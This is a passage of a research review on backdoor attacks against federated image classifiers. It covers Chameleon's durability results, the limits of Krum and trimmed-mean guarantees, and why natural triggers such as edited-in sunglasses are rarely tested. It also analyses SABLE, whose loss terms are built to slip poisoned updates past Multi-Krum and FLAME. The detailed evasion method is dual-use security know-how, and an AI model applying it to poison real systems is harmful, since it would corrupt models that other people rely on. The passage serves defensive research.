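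Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, worked on durability and say that their main aim was not to escape all advanced defences. They measure a backdoor's lifespan as

$$L(\gamma)=\max\{t:A(t)>\gamma\}-t_0$$

where $A(t)$ is the ASR in round $t$, $t_0$ is the round in which the attack ends and $\gamma$ is a threshold, usually 50%. They found that two groups of honest images had most of the influence on it. If the attacker wants green cars labelled as dogs, honest clients' pictures of other cars tend to erase the backdoor, while their pictures of dogs help to preserve it. Chameleon therefore trains the malicious model to represent the triggered images less like the first group and more like the second.

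Dai and Li compared Chameleon with three earlier methods on a system of 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The server clipped long updates. They took their CIFAR-10 triggers from Bagdasaryan and colleagues and chose more from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| Trigger | Lifespan with Chameleon (rounds) | Longest lifespan with an earlier method (rounds) |
|---|---|---|
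| Striped wall behind a car | 1,106 | 283 |
| Racing stripes on a car | 264 | 70 |
| Black background behind a bicycle | 661 | 229 |

With the striped wall as the trigger, switching to Chameleon made the backdoor last 3.9 times as long. With Chameleon as the method, switching the trigger from racing stripes to the striped wall made it last 4.2 times as long. The choice of trigger mattered about as much as the technique the paper introduced. Dai and Li think racing stripes did worse because their position and colour vary more from picture to picture. They also found that the best setting for one of Chameleon's parameters differed between a pixel pattern and the racing stripes, so a method tuned on patches may be badly tuned for natural features.

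These comparisons suggest that a sensible practice could have produced the gap. To show that a new way of training the malicious client works better than the old one, a researcher has to test both with the same trigger. If most researchers do this with triggers inherited from earlier papers, they learn a lot about updates but little about triggers. This is an inference from the design of the experiments, and no researcher gives it as a reason.

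Dao and colleagues' classification of attacks shows similar priorities. They group Neurotoxin and Chameleon as attacks that improve durability. Another group aims to evade defences and includes 3DFed, a 2023 framework for covert attacks, and Backdoor-Critical Layers, which concentrates on selected layers of the network. For data poisoning, they list fixed, dynamic and distributed patterns and edge cases, but have no class for natural attributes or physical objects.

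However, BackFed implements seven data-poisoning and seven model-poisoning attacks, so by simple count there is no imbalance. Researchers did vary the trigger, but mostly by changing how they computed an artificial pattern or divided it among clients.

Researchers who focused on the update sometimes used natural triggers too. Dai and Li tested the bicycles with black backgrounds against clipping combined with Krum, and against clipping combined with FLAME. With Krum, Chameleon's backdoor lasted 72 rounds and an ordinary attack's lasted 57. With FLAME, they lasted 102 and 17 rounds. Under clipping alone, Chameleon's lasted 661. Dai and Li therefore tested an existing-feature trigger in images against both Krum and FLAME three years before Herath and colleagues' work with sunglasses. However, their test covered only one trigger, and the lifespans do not show how high the ASR was during the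 attack.

### What the Byzantine guarantees leave out

Krum and the trimmed mean come from a theory in which a faulty machine may send any vector. A theorem that holds for every malicious vector also holds for those a client would produce by training on images with triggers such as sunglasses or corner patches. Someone testing such a theorem would therefore look for the most damaging vector and have no reason to try a different trigger. However, the theorems do not guarantee that the trained model is free of backdoors, so they do not justify ignoring triggers.

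Let $F(w)$ be the average loss of a model with parameters $w$ on ordinary data. For clients that send gradients, Blanchard and colleagues proved that under their assumptions Krum's output $G$ satisfies

$$\langle \mathbb{E}[G],\nabla F(w)\rangle\ \ge\ (1-\sin\alpha)\,\lVert\nabla F(w)\rVert^2$$

for some angle $\alpha$ below 90°. On average, then, a step based on Krum's choice still goes downhill. With further conditions on the loss and the step size, the gradient of $F$ tends to zero and training settles down.

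Yin and colleagues' result for the trimmed mean limits the error in the final parameters. If the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere and has a single lowest point, the distance from the best parameters is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

for $n$ machines with $N$ examples each, leaving aside logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the model. As before, $\beta$ is the fraction trimmed from each end.

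Both results concern $F$, and $F$ hardly registers a rare trigger. Suppose that a share $q$ of ordinary inputs contain the trigger, and that a backdoored model $w_b$ and a clean model $w_c$ behave identically on all the others. If their average losses on the triggered inputs are $\ell_b$ and $\ell_c$, then

$$F(w_b)-F(w_c)=q\,(\ell_b-\ell_c)$$

If no honest photograph contains the patch, $q=0$, so the two models have exactly the same loss and training could converge to either. Strong convexity would rule out such a tie at the minimum, but the losses of deep networks are not strongly convex. Even with strong convexity, the error bound allows the trained parameters to be some distance from the best ones, and a model within that distance may contain a backdoor.

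The formula does give a reason to distinguish between triggers. If the backdoor adds 5 to the loss on each triggered input, a feature found in 0.1% of inputs raises $F$ by only 0.005, while sunglasses in 5% of portraits would raise it by 0.25. A common natural trigger therefore has a disadvantage for the attacker that a patch does not, at least when the attacker wants the backdoor to work on everyone who has the feature.

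Researchers have stated part of this reason. Bagdasaryan and colleagues complain that these rules aim at convergence rather than integrity. Dai and Li write that Krum, the median and the trimmed mean "focus more on defending untargeted attacks", which worsen the model's overall performance. Dai and Li mainly use clipping. The rules' focus on untargeted attacks could explain why backdoor researchers would pass over Krum. The claim that worst-case theory discouraged researchers from trying different triggers is an inference.

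There are two good objections to this explanation. First, the limits of the guarantees had been in print since 2018, and known limits are a reason to experiment. Second, defences designed specifically for backdoors have also faced a narrow range of triggers, although they draw much less on this theory. Nguyen and colleagues compare 16 defences and list only three (FLDetector, FLAME and DeepSight) as aimed at backdoor attacks in general. They match most of the others to single patches, distributed patches or ordinary images with false labels.

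Nguyen and colleagues call existing defences mainly "attack-driven", because designers build them against known attacks. If attackers then try to beat those defences, both sides can keep using the same few triggers. This seems to explain the newer aggregation rules better than their distant origins in work on Byzantine faults.

### A term already in use

Semantic backdoors may also have seemed to be covered already. Federated researchers had used the term since 2018, but for features that inputs already have rather than accessories edited into a picture, as in Herath and colleagues' experiments. A team could therefore test a new defence against "semantic backdoors" using images that come with CIFAR-10, such as the green cars in *XMAM*.

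Surveys widened the meaning of "semantic" further. Nguyen and colleagues apply the term to relabelling an entire class, such as dogs as cats, as well as to edge cases and images from a generative network. Their definition even gives a pixel pattern as an example of a semantic property. In their comparison, seven of the 16 attacks use semantic data poisoning and six use artificial triggers, with two attacks in both groups. The seven include attacks with rare words, malware traffic and relabelled digits. From the totals alone, a reader could conclude that natural triggers had received more attention than patches.

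But in the same survey, Nguyen and colleagues call for tests in the physical world. They suggest building a dataset with a physical object as the trigger and propose a hybrid attack that would work with both digital and physical triggers, so their own broad category evidently did not mislead them. Dao and colleagues do not use "semantic" as a class, yet their list of attacks still has no category for a trigger such as sunglasses. The evidence that the old term led researchers to overlook the gap is therefore indirect, and no researcher reports having skipped an experiment because of the term.

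### Stronger triggers were already available

Showing that sunglasses work as a trigger against an aggregation rule may seem to add little if an optimised trigger can already defeat it. A3FL and IBA had high success rates under most of the rules in BackFed, and FTA did well in Qiao and colleagues' own experiments, in which at most one of the ten clients in a round was malicious. FTA's ASR under Multi-Krum was close to 100% on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. On the handwritten characters of FEMNIST, Multi-Krum reduced FTA's ASR by about 10% and the other attacks' ASR to zero.

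Against a trimmed mean that discarded the two highest and two lowest values of each parameter, FTA reached 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and about 96% on two other datasets. It did much worse on Tiny-ImageNet, although it still beat the other attacks by about 30 percentage points on average. The abstract's figure of more than 98% against eight defences is therefore too high. Qiao and colleagues also compared the updates and report that FTA's were more similar to honest clients' updates than an ordinary patch attack's were. These results gave researchers who wanted to beat a defence a good reason to optimise the trigger.

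The dates weaken this explanation considerably. FTA, A3FL and IBA all appeared in 2023, five years after the green-car backdoor, so they cannot explain why researchers neglected natural triggers before then.

Optimised triggers also cause practical difficulties during training. Dao and colleagues point out that IBA makes malicious clients train their trigger generator until it reaches a required ASR, which could delay their updates. Malicious clients using sunglasses as the trigger would only have to agree on the accessory and the target class. Dao and colleagues also found that the official code for A3FL allowed pixel values that no real image could have. Correcting this made the attack significantly less effective, so the error may explain part of its early reputation. The corrected attack still performed well in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

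Neither Qiao and colleagues nor Dao and colleagues say that the success of optimised triggers made natural ones not worth testing, so this is an inference. A natural trigger with a lower ASR could still be more dangerous where the attacker cannot edit the input.

### Ranking the reasons

The privacy of client data is the explanation with the most direct support, since Qiao and colleagues give it as a reason why triggers need not look natural during training. It explains only part of the gap. Competition over the update has less direct support but probably explains more. The surveys, the benchmark and Dai and Li's stated aim all show that researchers prioritised the update, though it is an inference that this crowded out work on triggers.

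The Byzantine origin of the rules ranks third among the explanations, because researchers say the rules were meant for a different kind of attack but do not connect this with their choice of triggers. The older meaning of "semantic" has weaker support, because it rests on how researchers sorted attacks and because Nguyen and colleagues were not misled by the label. The success of optimised triggers is the weakest explanation for the whole period, though it may have mattered more after 2023.

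## What makes semantic and physical triggers hard to test in federated experiments?

To test sunglasses as a trigger in federated learning, a researcher would need enough suitable images to divide among many clients and enough computing time to repeat the attack under several aggregation rules. Standard image datasets and benchmark programs make this easy for a square of pixels, but they leave much more of the work to the researcher when the trigger is an object that someone wears.

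### Small pictures of digits, animals and vehicles

Dao and colleagues built BackFed around image sets that most federated researchers already use.

| Image set | What the pictures show | Size in pixels | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28×28 | 60,000 |
| FEMNIST | Handwritten letters and digits | 28×28 | 805,263 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 32×32 | 50,000 |
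| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 varied classes | 64×64 | 100,000 |

A sunglasses trigger needs images of faces, but handwritten-digit datasets contain none and CIFAR-10 has no class of people. Resolution is also a problem. Wenger and colleagues' photographs and Herath and colleagues' edited portraits both measure 224×224 pixels, 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. A pair of sunglasses 90 pixels wide and 30 high would shrink to about 13 by 4 at CIFAR-10's resolution. A network could probably still learn this trigger, which has twice the area of BackFed's 5×5 patch, but a person would see a dark smudge. The experiment would therefore reveal little about how a recognisable accessory differs from a patch.

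Triggers based on existing features avoid this difficulty. CIFAR-10 already contains green cars, for example, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues found only 30 of them. Tiny-ImageNet is more promising because it comes from ImageNet, where Wenger and colleagues found usable physical triggers, but many of the objects would be hard to make out at 64×64 pixels.

Researchers use small tasks partly by choice. Dao and colleagues limited their models to 20 million parameters and each client to 500 training examples because the devices in a federation often have little computing power.

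Researchers who propose defences have similar habits. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences against poisoning in federated learning. It reports in the main text that 30% of the papers used MNIST, but in the abstract that about 30% used only MNIST. Only 20% used FEMNIST. About half used IID data, and 24% tested the cross-device setting, in which the server picks a small fraction of a very large number of clients each round. Khan and colleagues object to MNIST because the task is so easy that an attack may fail whether or not the defence works. Their survey covers all kinds of poisoning, so its figures describe the field's usual experiments, not backdoor tests in particular.

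They recommend FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and text data, which are harder than MNIST but equally unsuitable for testing a worn trigger such as sunglasses. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, also criticise the reliance on simple image sets, but use CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST for the image tasks in their own software, TFLlib. Both groups want more realistic client data, devices and attackers, but neither asks for more realistic triggers.

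The standard image sets therefore favour patches, but researchers did not have to use them. Gu and colleagues showed in 2017 that a sticker on a road sign makes a good trigger, and Liu and colleagues ran a federated attack on German road signs in 2024. Habit seems to explain the neglect of natural triggers better than a lack of suitable images does. This is an inference, as none of these researchers gives image size or subject matter as a reason for leaving them out.

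### Photographs, consent and a hundred clients

A physical trigger needs photographs of the same subjects with and without the object, and the object has to appear with several classes. Wenger and colleagues photographed each of their ten volunteers at least 40 times without a trigger and at least 144 times with one. Their university's ethics board approved the study, and every volunteer gave written consent. The pictures were kept on a secure server and used only by the team, so another group would have had to negotiate access or recruit its own volunteers.

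Even with access, a federated learning researcher would have too few photographs. Divided among 100 clients, the 3,205 photographs come to about 32 each, of which about five have no trigger and 27 show one of the seven trigger objects. Most of those 27 are of no use in a test of a single trigger. After setting aside a fifth of the trigger-free photographs for testing, the researcher has 428 left for training, or about four per client. The task is to recognise ten people, so most clients would have no photographs of most of them. CIFAR-10 provides 500 images per client, and matching that would take 50,000 photographs, nearly 16 times as many as the collection has.

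The shortage mainly affects the honest clients. Only malicious clients need photographs of the trigger, and each object appears in about 380 photographs on average. Ten malicious clients could therefore have up to 38 each, or fewer once the researcher sets some aside for testing.

A smaller federation would be more practical. With eight clients, each would have about 53 trigger-free photographs, which might be enough to adapt a network already trained on faces. Wenger and colleagues did this in the centralised setting, training only the last layers and adding flipped, rotated and shifted copies of each picture. But in a federated version, clients would send changes to those layers alone, so the experiment would not show how Krum or FLAME handles an update to a whole network. Alternatively, each volunteer could be one client, as with photographs on people's own phones. Each client would then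 hold a single class, making the data extremely non-IID.

Besides the effort of taking the photographs, Wenger and colleagues (2022) mentioned privacy concerns and having to use whatever objects researchers have to hand. They were describing research on physical triggers in general, so their account is only indirect evidence about federated learning, where collecting the pictures is a bigger problem because they must be divided among clients.

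They also released the program they had used to find triggers in ImageNet and Open Images. They required at least 250 images per class, so a ten-class problem could have as few as 2,500 images, or 25 for each of 100 clients, though common objects would give more. The program may not supply enough data for a large federation, but from 2022 a researcher could have used it for a small one without taking any photographs.

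### Editing pictures instead of taking them

Image-editing models offer another way round the shortage. MGIE, released in 2024, edits a picture to follow a written instruction. Herath and colleagues, who used it to make their triggers, report that the user supplies a portrait and a request such as "add black sunglasses to this person", and may also mark the area around the eyes. The model leaves the rest of the portrait unchanged.

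A researcher with an image editor can start from a large public collection and edit only the pictures that the attacker needs. Herath and colleagues' two malicious clients had 300 edited portraits each, so training required 600 edits, and testing required more. Editing also provides pictures of each face with and without the object in the same pose and light, which is hard to do with a camera.

Herath and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot tune such a trigger as easily as a patch. If the trigger is a pattern $\delta$ added to the image, the attacker can improve it in small steps by following the gradient of the loss:

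$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\delta-\eta\,\nabla_\delta\,\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y^*\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. With an editor $E$, the attacker instead chooses an instruction $c$ from a list $C$:

$$\min_{c\in C}\ \mathcal L\big(f_\theta(E(x,c)),\,y^*\big)$$

An attacker cannot change "black sunglasses" into "red scarf" in small steps, so they have to make pictures for each candidate trigger and compare the results. The image editor is a neural network, so in principle an attacker could compute gradients through parts of it, but this would take a lot of computation and the result might no longer look natural. The difficulty matters most to someone trying to build the strongest possible attack, because a researcher who only wants to compare sunglasses with an ordinary fixed patch does not need to optimise either.

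Screening the pictures is a more basic difficulty. Herath and colleagues discarded by hand any edit with an obvious fault, such as a distorted face or inconsistent lighting. Hand screening is manageable for several hundred pictures, but BackFed's usual procedure would require many more. Its malicious clients poison part of every training batch, which is simple when the program can instantly paste a patch onto any image. To do the same with sunglasses, a researcher would need an edited copy of every image that a malicious client holds. Ten malicious clients with 500 images each would need 5,000 edits, and measuring the ASR on a test set like CIFAR-10's, with 9,000 images outside the target class, would need another 9,000. The researcher could poison a fixed subset instead, as Herath and colleagues did, but would then have to run the patch attack in the same way for a fair comparison.

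Screening may also make the test easier than real use. If the editor tends to fail on faces in profile or in poor light, discarding the failures removes cases in which real sunglasses might not work. If every triggered picture has been through the editor and no clean one has, the network may learn faint traces left by the editor rather than the sunglasses. A researcher could check for this by making an unrelated edit to some clean portraits, or by testing the finished model on photographs of people in real sunglasses. Wenger and colleagues' centralised results suggest that a backdoor trained with pasted sunglasses can work with real ones, but those experiments used different software and no aggregation rule.

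### Counting the runs

Federated experiments also have more settings to vary. Suppose that a researcher wants to compare five triggers under plain averaging and eight robust rules. Published attacks have used Dirichlet parameters of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so the researcher tries all three levels of non-IID data. Attackers control 1%, 5% or 10% of the clients, and each combination runs with three random seeds:

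$$5\times 9\times 3\times 3\times 3=1{,}215$$

A centralised comparison of the same five triggers, with three seeds and everything else fixed, takes 15 runs.

Repeating each combination with several seeds is particularly important in federated learning because the server selects clients at random. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects ten per round, about a third of the rounds include no malicious client. An attack can therefore look strong or weak depending on when its clients take part. Chen and colleagues found in their 2026 tests that attacks became markedly less stable under practical conditions. They recommend averaging the ASR over the last tenth of training and reporting how much it varies, rather than relying on the final round.

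BackFed's CIFAR-10 schedule gives an idea of the cost. Runs that differ only in the attack can share the clean training, which takes 2,000 rounds, and the adaptation to the server's rule:

| Stage | Separate runs needed | Rounds per run | Total rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 9 | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Adapting to the rule | 81 | 300 | 24,300 |
| Attack and aftermath | 1,215 | 600 | 729,000 |

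The total is 771,300 rounds, each with ten clients to train. Herath and colleagues found that an honest client took 1.59 seconds to train a ResNet-18 for one pass over its 1,000 portraits on an A100 graphics processor. At that speed, training the clients one after another on a single A100 would take about 142 days, not counting aggregation, testing or the extra time that malicious clients need. BackFed reduces this time by training clients in parallel. Dao and colleagues report that, with 100 clients per round on CIFAR-10, it runs more than seven times as fast as FLPoison, an earlier benchmark.

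A single image set would not be enough either, because the trigger's effect on detection can depend on the images. In BackFed's CIFAR-10 experiments, Multi-Krum detected more than 80% of the malicious updates whatever the trigger. On FEMNIST, it detected 26.3% of those from the fixed patch, 2.1% of those from edge cases and 0.2% of those from the optimised trigger IBA. A second image set would double the number of runs to 2,430.

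These numbers help explain why published comparisons omit so many combinations, but they do not explain well why natural triggers in particular are missing, because the extra settings multiply the work for patches just as much. A researcher could also start with sunglasses alone, testing nine aggregation rules with one level of non-IID data, one attacker share and three seeds, which takes 27 runs. No researcher cited here says that the amount of computation prevented such a test, so this explanation is also an inference.

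### What shared code makes easy, and what it gets wrong

Ready-made software reduces the work, but it also influences which experiments people run. Of the 14 general federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues compared, only three (IBM FL, FedScope and Flower) provided Krum or a similar robust aggregation rule. A researcher using one of the others would have to write the rules first.

Specialised benchmarks provide more. Dao and colleagues describe Backdoors101 as a popular framework for developing attacks and defences, and FLPoison as the benchmark most like their own. They say earlier frameworks are slow, hard to extend and mostly limited to images divided artificially among clients. Their own benchmark, BackFed, adds text and naturally divided data, but researchers who wanted to test an accessory or a physical object as a trigger would have to add the images and the code to load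 them.

A researcher who uses TFLlib to test natural triggers under robust aggregation has to add both the trigger and the robust rule. TFLlib includes six backdoor attacks (the distributed patch, edge cases, A3FL, model replacement, Neurotoxin and CerP), but none is designed around an added attribute or a physical object. Its server only uses FedAvg, which Chen and colleagues chose because they wanted to measure the risk to real platforms, most of which use it.

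Researchers plausibly tend to test whichever triggers their software already includes. None of these papers records why anyone chose a trigger, so the evidence is indirect. The causation may also run the other way, with programmers including the triggers that earlier papers made popular.

Comparing triggers requires new runs rather than combined results from different papers, because the papers use different basic settings. Dao and colleagues found differences in the number of attackers, the share of poisoned data, the learning rates and the way the server weights its clients. In some studies the attacker appears in a single round, in others at fixed intervals, and in others throughout a set period. In some, all malicious clients have the same data, which Dao and colleagues found greatly affects how well methods such as Neurotoxin and Chameleon work and how long their backdoors last. If a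 sunglasses trigger did worse in one paper than a patch trigger did in another, any of these differences could be the cause.

Coding mistakes add to the confusion. According to Dao and colleagues, most attacks insert the trigger at the wrong point, after the program has normalised the image. Normalisation subtracts a mean $\mu$ from each pixel value $x$ and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$:

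$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

A program that pastes the value $v$ into the normalised image in effect sets a pixel of the original to brightness $\mu+\sigma v$. Suppose brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, with $\mu=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.25$. A value of 1, meant as white, then corresponds to a light grey of 0.75. A value of 3 corresponds to 1.25, which is brighter than white and cannot occur in any image file.

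Real sunglasses are in the picture before normalisation, so this mistake cannot affect them. But it can distort the patch results used for comparison, because impossible pixel values may explain some of a patch's success. A fair comparison therefore requires rerunning the patch attack with corrected code.

Dao and colleagues also found that Neurotoxin's experiments trained and tested the backdoor on the same data. They found a mistake in 3DFed's code that seriously weakened DeepSight, one of the defences 3DFed was supposed to beat. They acknowledge that their own benchmark may contain errors, for example in a trigger's position or brightness.

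Federated learning researchers have known about the lack of physical tests since at least 2023, when Nguyen and colleagues called for them. They warned that a digital trigger may be lost when a camera photographs it from a screen or print, and that its success depends on its position and appearance. They suggested applying physical transformations to the training images to make the backdoor more robust, but did not discuss who would photograph real objects or how to divide the pictures among clients.

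Two members of that team, Khoa Doan and Kok-Seng Wong, also worked on BackFed (Dao and colleagues), which appeared two years later without a physical trigger. BackFed mentions that centralised research has produced stealthier fixed triggers, citing the 2017 work with sunglasses and the 2020 work with reflections, and says such methods "can be directly applied to the FL domain". That is true of the poisoning step, since a malicious client can train on any images. But the backdoor may not survive Krum or FLAME, and BackFed did not test any of the triggers it cites.

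## What happened when semantic triggers were tested against robust aggregation?

At the 2026 DSN conference on dependable computer systems, Herath and colleagues presented SABLE, an attack that uses edited accessories as triggers. They tested it under FedAvg, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FilterFL, and its attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 59.8% to 100%. They conclude that tests with corner patches substantially underestimate the threat. Their results show that a natural-looking trigger can work under robust aggregation, but they did not test a patch, so the results don't show that one would have worked less well.

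### Sunglasses, a blue hat and three terms

The portrait task uses 8,000 pictures from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, divided evenly among eight clients. The model classifies the person's hair colour as black, blond, brown or grey. Two clients are malicious, and each holds 300 portraits with sunglasses edited in, all labelled "black", along with the unedited originals. In the road-sign task, the eight clients share 4,000 pictures of German signs. Each malicious client has 100 pictures of stop signs with a small blue hat just above the plate, labelled as a sign about priority, such as "yield".

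The clients' data are non-IID. All eight clients take part in every round, so a quarter of the updates in each round are malicious. If the edited pictures count towards each client's quota, they make up 7.5% of the portraits and 5% of the signs. Wenger and colleagues needed 15% to 25% for objects on faces, although their networks had to recognise people rather than hair colours.

A malicious client in SABLE minimises a sum of three terms:

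$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}\;+\;\lambda_{\mathrm{sep}}\big[\delta-\lVert\phi_\theta(x^c)-\phi_\theta(x^t)\rVert_2^2\big]_+\;+\;\frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{reg}}}{|S|}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^{(g)}\rVert_2^2$$

Here $x^c$ is a clean portrait and $x^t$ is the same portrait with sunglasses. The function $\phi_\theta$ gives the activations in the network's penultimate layer, $\theta^{(g)}$ is the global model the server has just sent out, and $|S|$ is the number of trainable parameters. The brackets $[\cdot]_+$ turn negative values into zero, and the two $\lambda$s are weights.

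The classification term, $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}$, installs the backdoor by training the model to predict the true hair colour for people without sunglasses and "black" for people wearing them.

The network may represent a portrait almost identically with and without the sunglasses, so the separation term penalises the model until the two representations are a set distance apart. Because the face, pose and background are the same in both versions, the client should learn only the change that the sunglasses make.

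The regularisation term keeps the malicious model close to the global one, so that its update is small. A short calculation suggests why this could fool a rule that compares distances. Write each honest update as $\Delta_i=\mu+v_i$, where $\mu$ is the part that honest clients have in common and the $v_i$ are independent, average zero and have an expected squared length of $s^2$. Then

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2=2s^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E\,\lVert\Delta_i-0\rVert^2=\lVert\mu\rVert^2+s^2$$

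An update near zero is therefore closer to the honest updates than they are to one another whenever $\lVert\mu\rVert^2<s^2$, that is, when honest clients differ more than they agree. Non-IID data make this more likely. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had exploited the same weakness against Krum in 2018. An update of exactly zero would carry no backdoor, so the classification term pushes the update away from zero.

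For comparison, Herath and colleagues trained malicious clients on clean and edited pictures without SABLE's separation and regularisation terms. They call this baseline "Bagdasaryan-style", but it neither scales up its updates nor includes a loss term for evading a defence, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues allowed their attacker to do both. The baseline is therefore a sensible control for SABLE's added terms but a poor substitute for the 2018 attack.

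### Where the extra terms helped

Each cell gives the baseline's average ASR and then SABLE's, in per cent.

| Server's rule | Portraits, ResNet-18 | Portraits, VGG-16 | Road signs, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 77.2 / 81.3 | 91.6 / 91.7 | 96.6 / 100.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0 / 86.5 | 84.7 / 83.6 | 97.8 / 99.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1 / 84.5 | 79.1 / 94.5 | 63.4 / 98.4 |
| FLAME | 59.3 / 59.8 | 70.3 / 80.2 | 98.8 / 99.4 |
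| FilterFL | 62.1 / 87.8 | 57.6 / 78.1 | 89.8 / 90.0 |

SABLE's advantage is large under Multi-Krum in all three columns and under FilterFL on portraits, but mostly small elsewhere. Under the trimmed mean, the baseline already had an ASR of at least 80%, so a malicious client needed only poisoned pictures and ordinary training to succeed. FLAME did not protect the road signs from either attack. On portraits with ResNet-18, it held both attacks to an ASR of about 60%, and the half-point difference between them is much smaller than the standard deviations (10.4 points for the baseline and 7.7 for SABLE).

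Those standard deviations need some care. Herath and colleagues computed them from the models of the last ten rounds, across several random seeds. Models from neighbouring rounds of one run resemble each other, so ten of them provide much less information than ten separate runs would. The 32-point gain under Multi-Krum with ResNet-18 is probably still real, since SABLE's standard deviation there is 6.9 points and the baseline's is 0.8.

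This gain came with a loss of clean accuracy in some settings. On portraits with ResNet-18, SABLE's clean accuracy under Multi-Krum was 79.5%, compared with 89.9% for the baseline and 87.5% for a model that the six honest clients trained alone. On road signs it was 92.5%, against 96.7% for the baseline. With VGG-16 on portraits, SABLE lost no clean accuracy. The losses may have occurred because Multi-Krum kept malicious updates in place of honest ones, and with non-IID data a dropped client may hold many of the examples of one hair colour. The abstract describes SABLE as "preserving benign test accuracy", which overstates the result in the setting where the attack gained most.

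When all clients were honest, FilterFL lowered accuracy more than the other rules did. Accuracy on road signs was 78.9% under FilterFL and between 94% and 97% under the others.

Herath and colleagues infer from the ASRs that Multi-Krum discards many of the baseline's updates and lets SABLE's through. This is plausible, but the benchmark by Dao and colleagues showed that ASR is an unreliable guide to which updates a filter removed. More of SABLE's updates may have passed the filter, each one may have had a greater effect, or both. A plot of the network's internal representations under Multi-Krum shows that more of the portraits with sunglasses moved into the region of black-haired people with SABLE than with the baseline, which fits either explanation.

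### What the experiments leave open

Testing the claim about patches would require both a patch and sunglasses, each tested with and without SABLE's extra training terms. Herath and colleagues tested only sunglasses, with and without the terms, so their results show the effect of the terms but not of the trigger. Results from other studies cannot replace the missing patch tests. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, a plain patch did much better under FLAME than SABLE did on portraits with ResNet-18, and much worse under Multi-Krum, but the images, the number of clients and the attacker's share all differed.

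Herath and colleagues also do not report the ASR of an unattacked model, so their results include any mistakes that a clean model would make on the same edited portraits. Measuring this would have taken little extra work, because they had already trained a model with honest clients alone under every rule and needed only to run the edited test portraits through it. Later results on the same collection of portraits suggest that the correction would be at most a few percentage points, though those results come from different edits.

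The model may also have learned traces of the image editor, since the same editor added the sunglasses to both the training and the test portraits. SABLE's separation term could make this worse, because it rewards the network for enlarging any difference between the two versions of a portrait. This is an inference from the design.

Herath and colleagues tested their triggers only on edited images. They suggest that an attacker could fix a hat to a real stop sign, and their plans for future work include tests with printed signs and wearable accessories. Success on edited images may not carry over to real scenes. *FIGhost* (2025), a study of traffic-sign triggers in fluorescent ink, describes many earlier triggers as difficult to use in the physical world and highly vulnerable to environmental conditions.

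Still, unlike the earlier federated experiments, these results show that a backdoor triggered by an accessory whose appearance varies with the face and the light can survive coordinate-wise trimming without any special training. With special training, it can also survive Multi-Krum. How much of this is due to the trigger being an accessory remains unknown.

### Black glasses for black hair

The same team, Herath and colleagues, did vary the trigger in a June 2026 paper on trigger colour. They edited black or white sunglasses, or a black or white face mask, onto the same portraits and kept everything else fixed. Two of ten clients were malicious, and pictures with a trigger made up 6% of all training data. In some runs the attacker wanted black-haired people classified as blond, and in others the reverse. The table gives the ASR in per cent with its standard deviation.

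| Accessory and attack | Black, plain attack, no defence | White, plain attack, no defence | Black, SABLE, Multi-Krum | White, SABLE, Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, black hair to blond | 84.7 ± 11.1 | 91.7 ± 2.1 | 71.8 ± 35.5 | 86.1 ± 11.1 |
| Mask, blond hair to black | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 91.3 ± 4.2 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 95.5 ± 0.8 |
| Sunglasses, black hair to blond | 87.9 ± 4.4 | 94.1 ± 2.3 | 90.1 ± 2.6 | 96.9 ± 2.2 |
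| Sunglasses, blond hair to black | 96.6 ± 1.4 | 93.0 ± 1.1 | 97.7 ± 1.2 | 94.9 ± 1.2 |

In all eight comparisons, white triggers worked better when the target was blond hair and black triggers worked better when it was black hair. If colour made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance once in 256 times. The comparisons share portraits and clients, so they are not independent, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss.

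The size of the benefit from a well-matched colour is less certain. Herath and colleagues put it at about 3% to 7%, but their own averages differ by 2.8 to 14.3 percentage points. The largest difference comes from the black mask under Multi-Krum, where the average is close to meaningless because the standard deviation is 35.5 points. ASR cannot exceed 100%, so a spread that wide around an average of 71.8% means at least one measurement fell below 50%, and probably far below. Clean accuracy in the same runs varied by 12.6 points, which suggests that training sometimes went badly wrong.

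It is also unclear how much of the colour effect comes from the backdoor. A clean hair-colour classifier might well predict "black" more often when a large black object is on the face. The study again does not report the ASR of an unattacked model, which would have shown whether this happens.

Comparing the two halves of the table also cannot isolate the effect of Multi-Krum on a semantic trigger, because the undefended runs used plain poisoning while the runs with Multi-Krum used SABLE with Neurotoxin-style gradient masking. With sunglasses, the ASR was slightly higher in the defended runs, presumably because the stronger attack more than offset the filtering.

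The colour result bears on SABLE's original experiments, which paired black sunglasses with black hair as the target, the more favourable choice for the attacker. White sunglasses lowered the ASR by only 2.8 points in the corresponding runs under Multi-Krum, so the choice is unlikely to explain much of SABLE's success. But across the study, changing an accessory's colour shifted the ASR by more than SABLE's extra terms did under FedAvg, so a single pair of sunglasses is not a reliable sample of semantic triggers.

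### An outside test, without a server

Another team tested SABLE in September 2026. *CACTUS* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) introduced a new attack and compared it with SABLE and four others in decentralised federated learning, where there is no server. Each participant, or node, trains its model, exchanges it with its neighbours and applies an aggregation rule to the models it receives. A backdoor therefore has to spread from node to node, and each honest node may filter it out.

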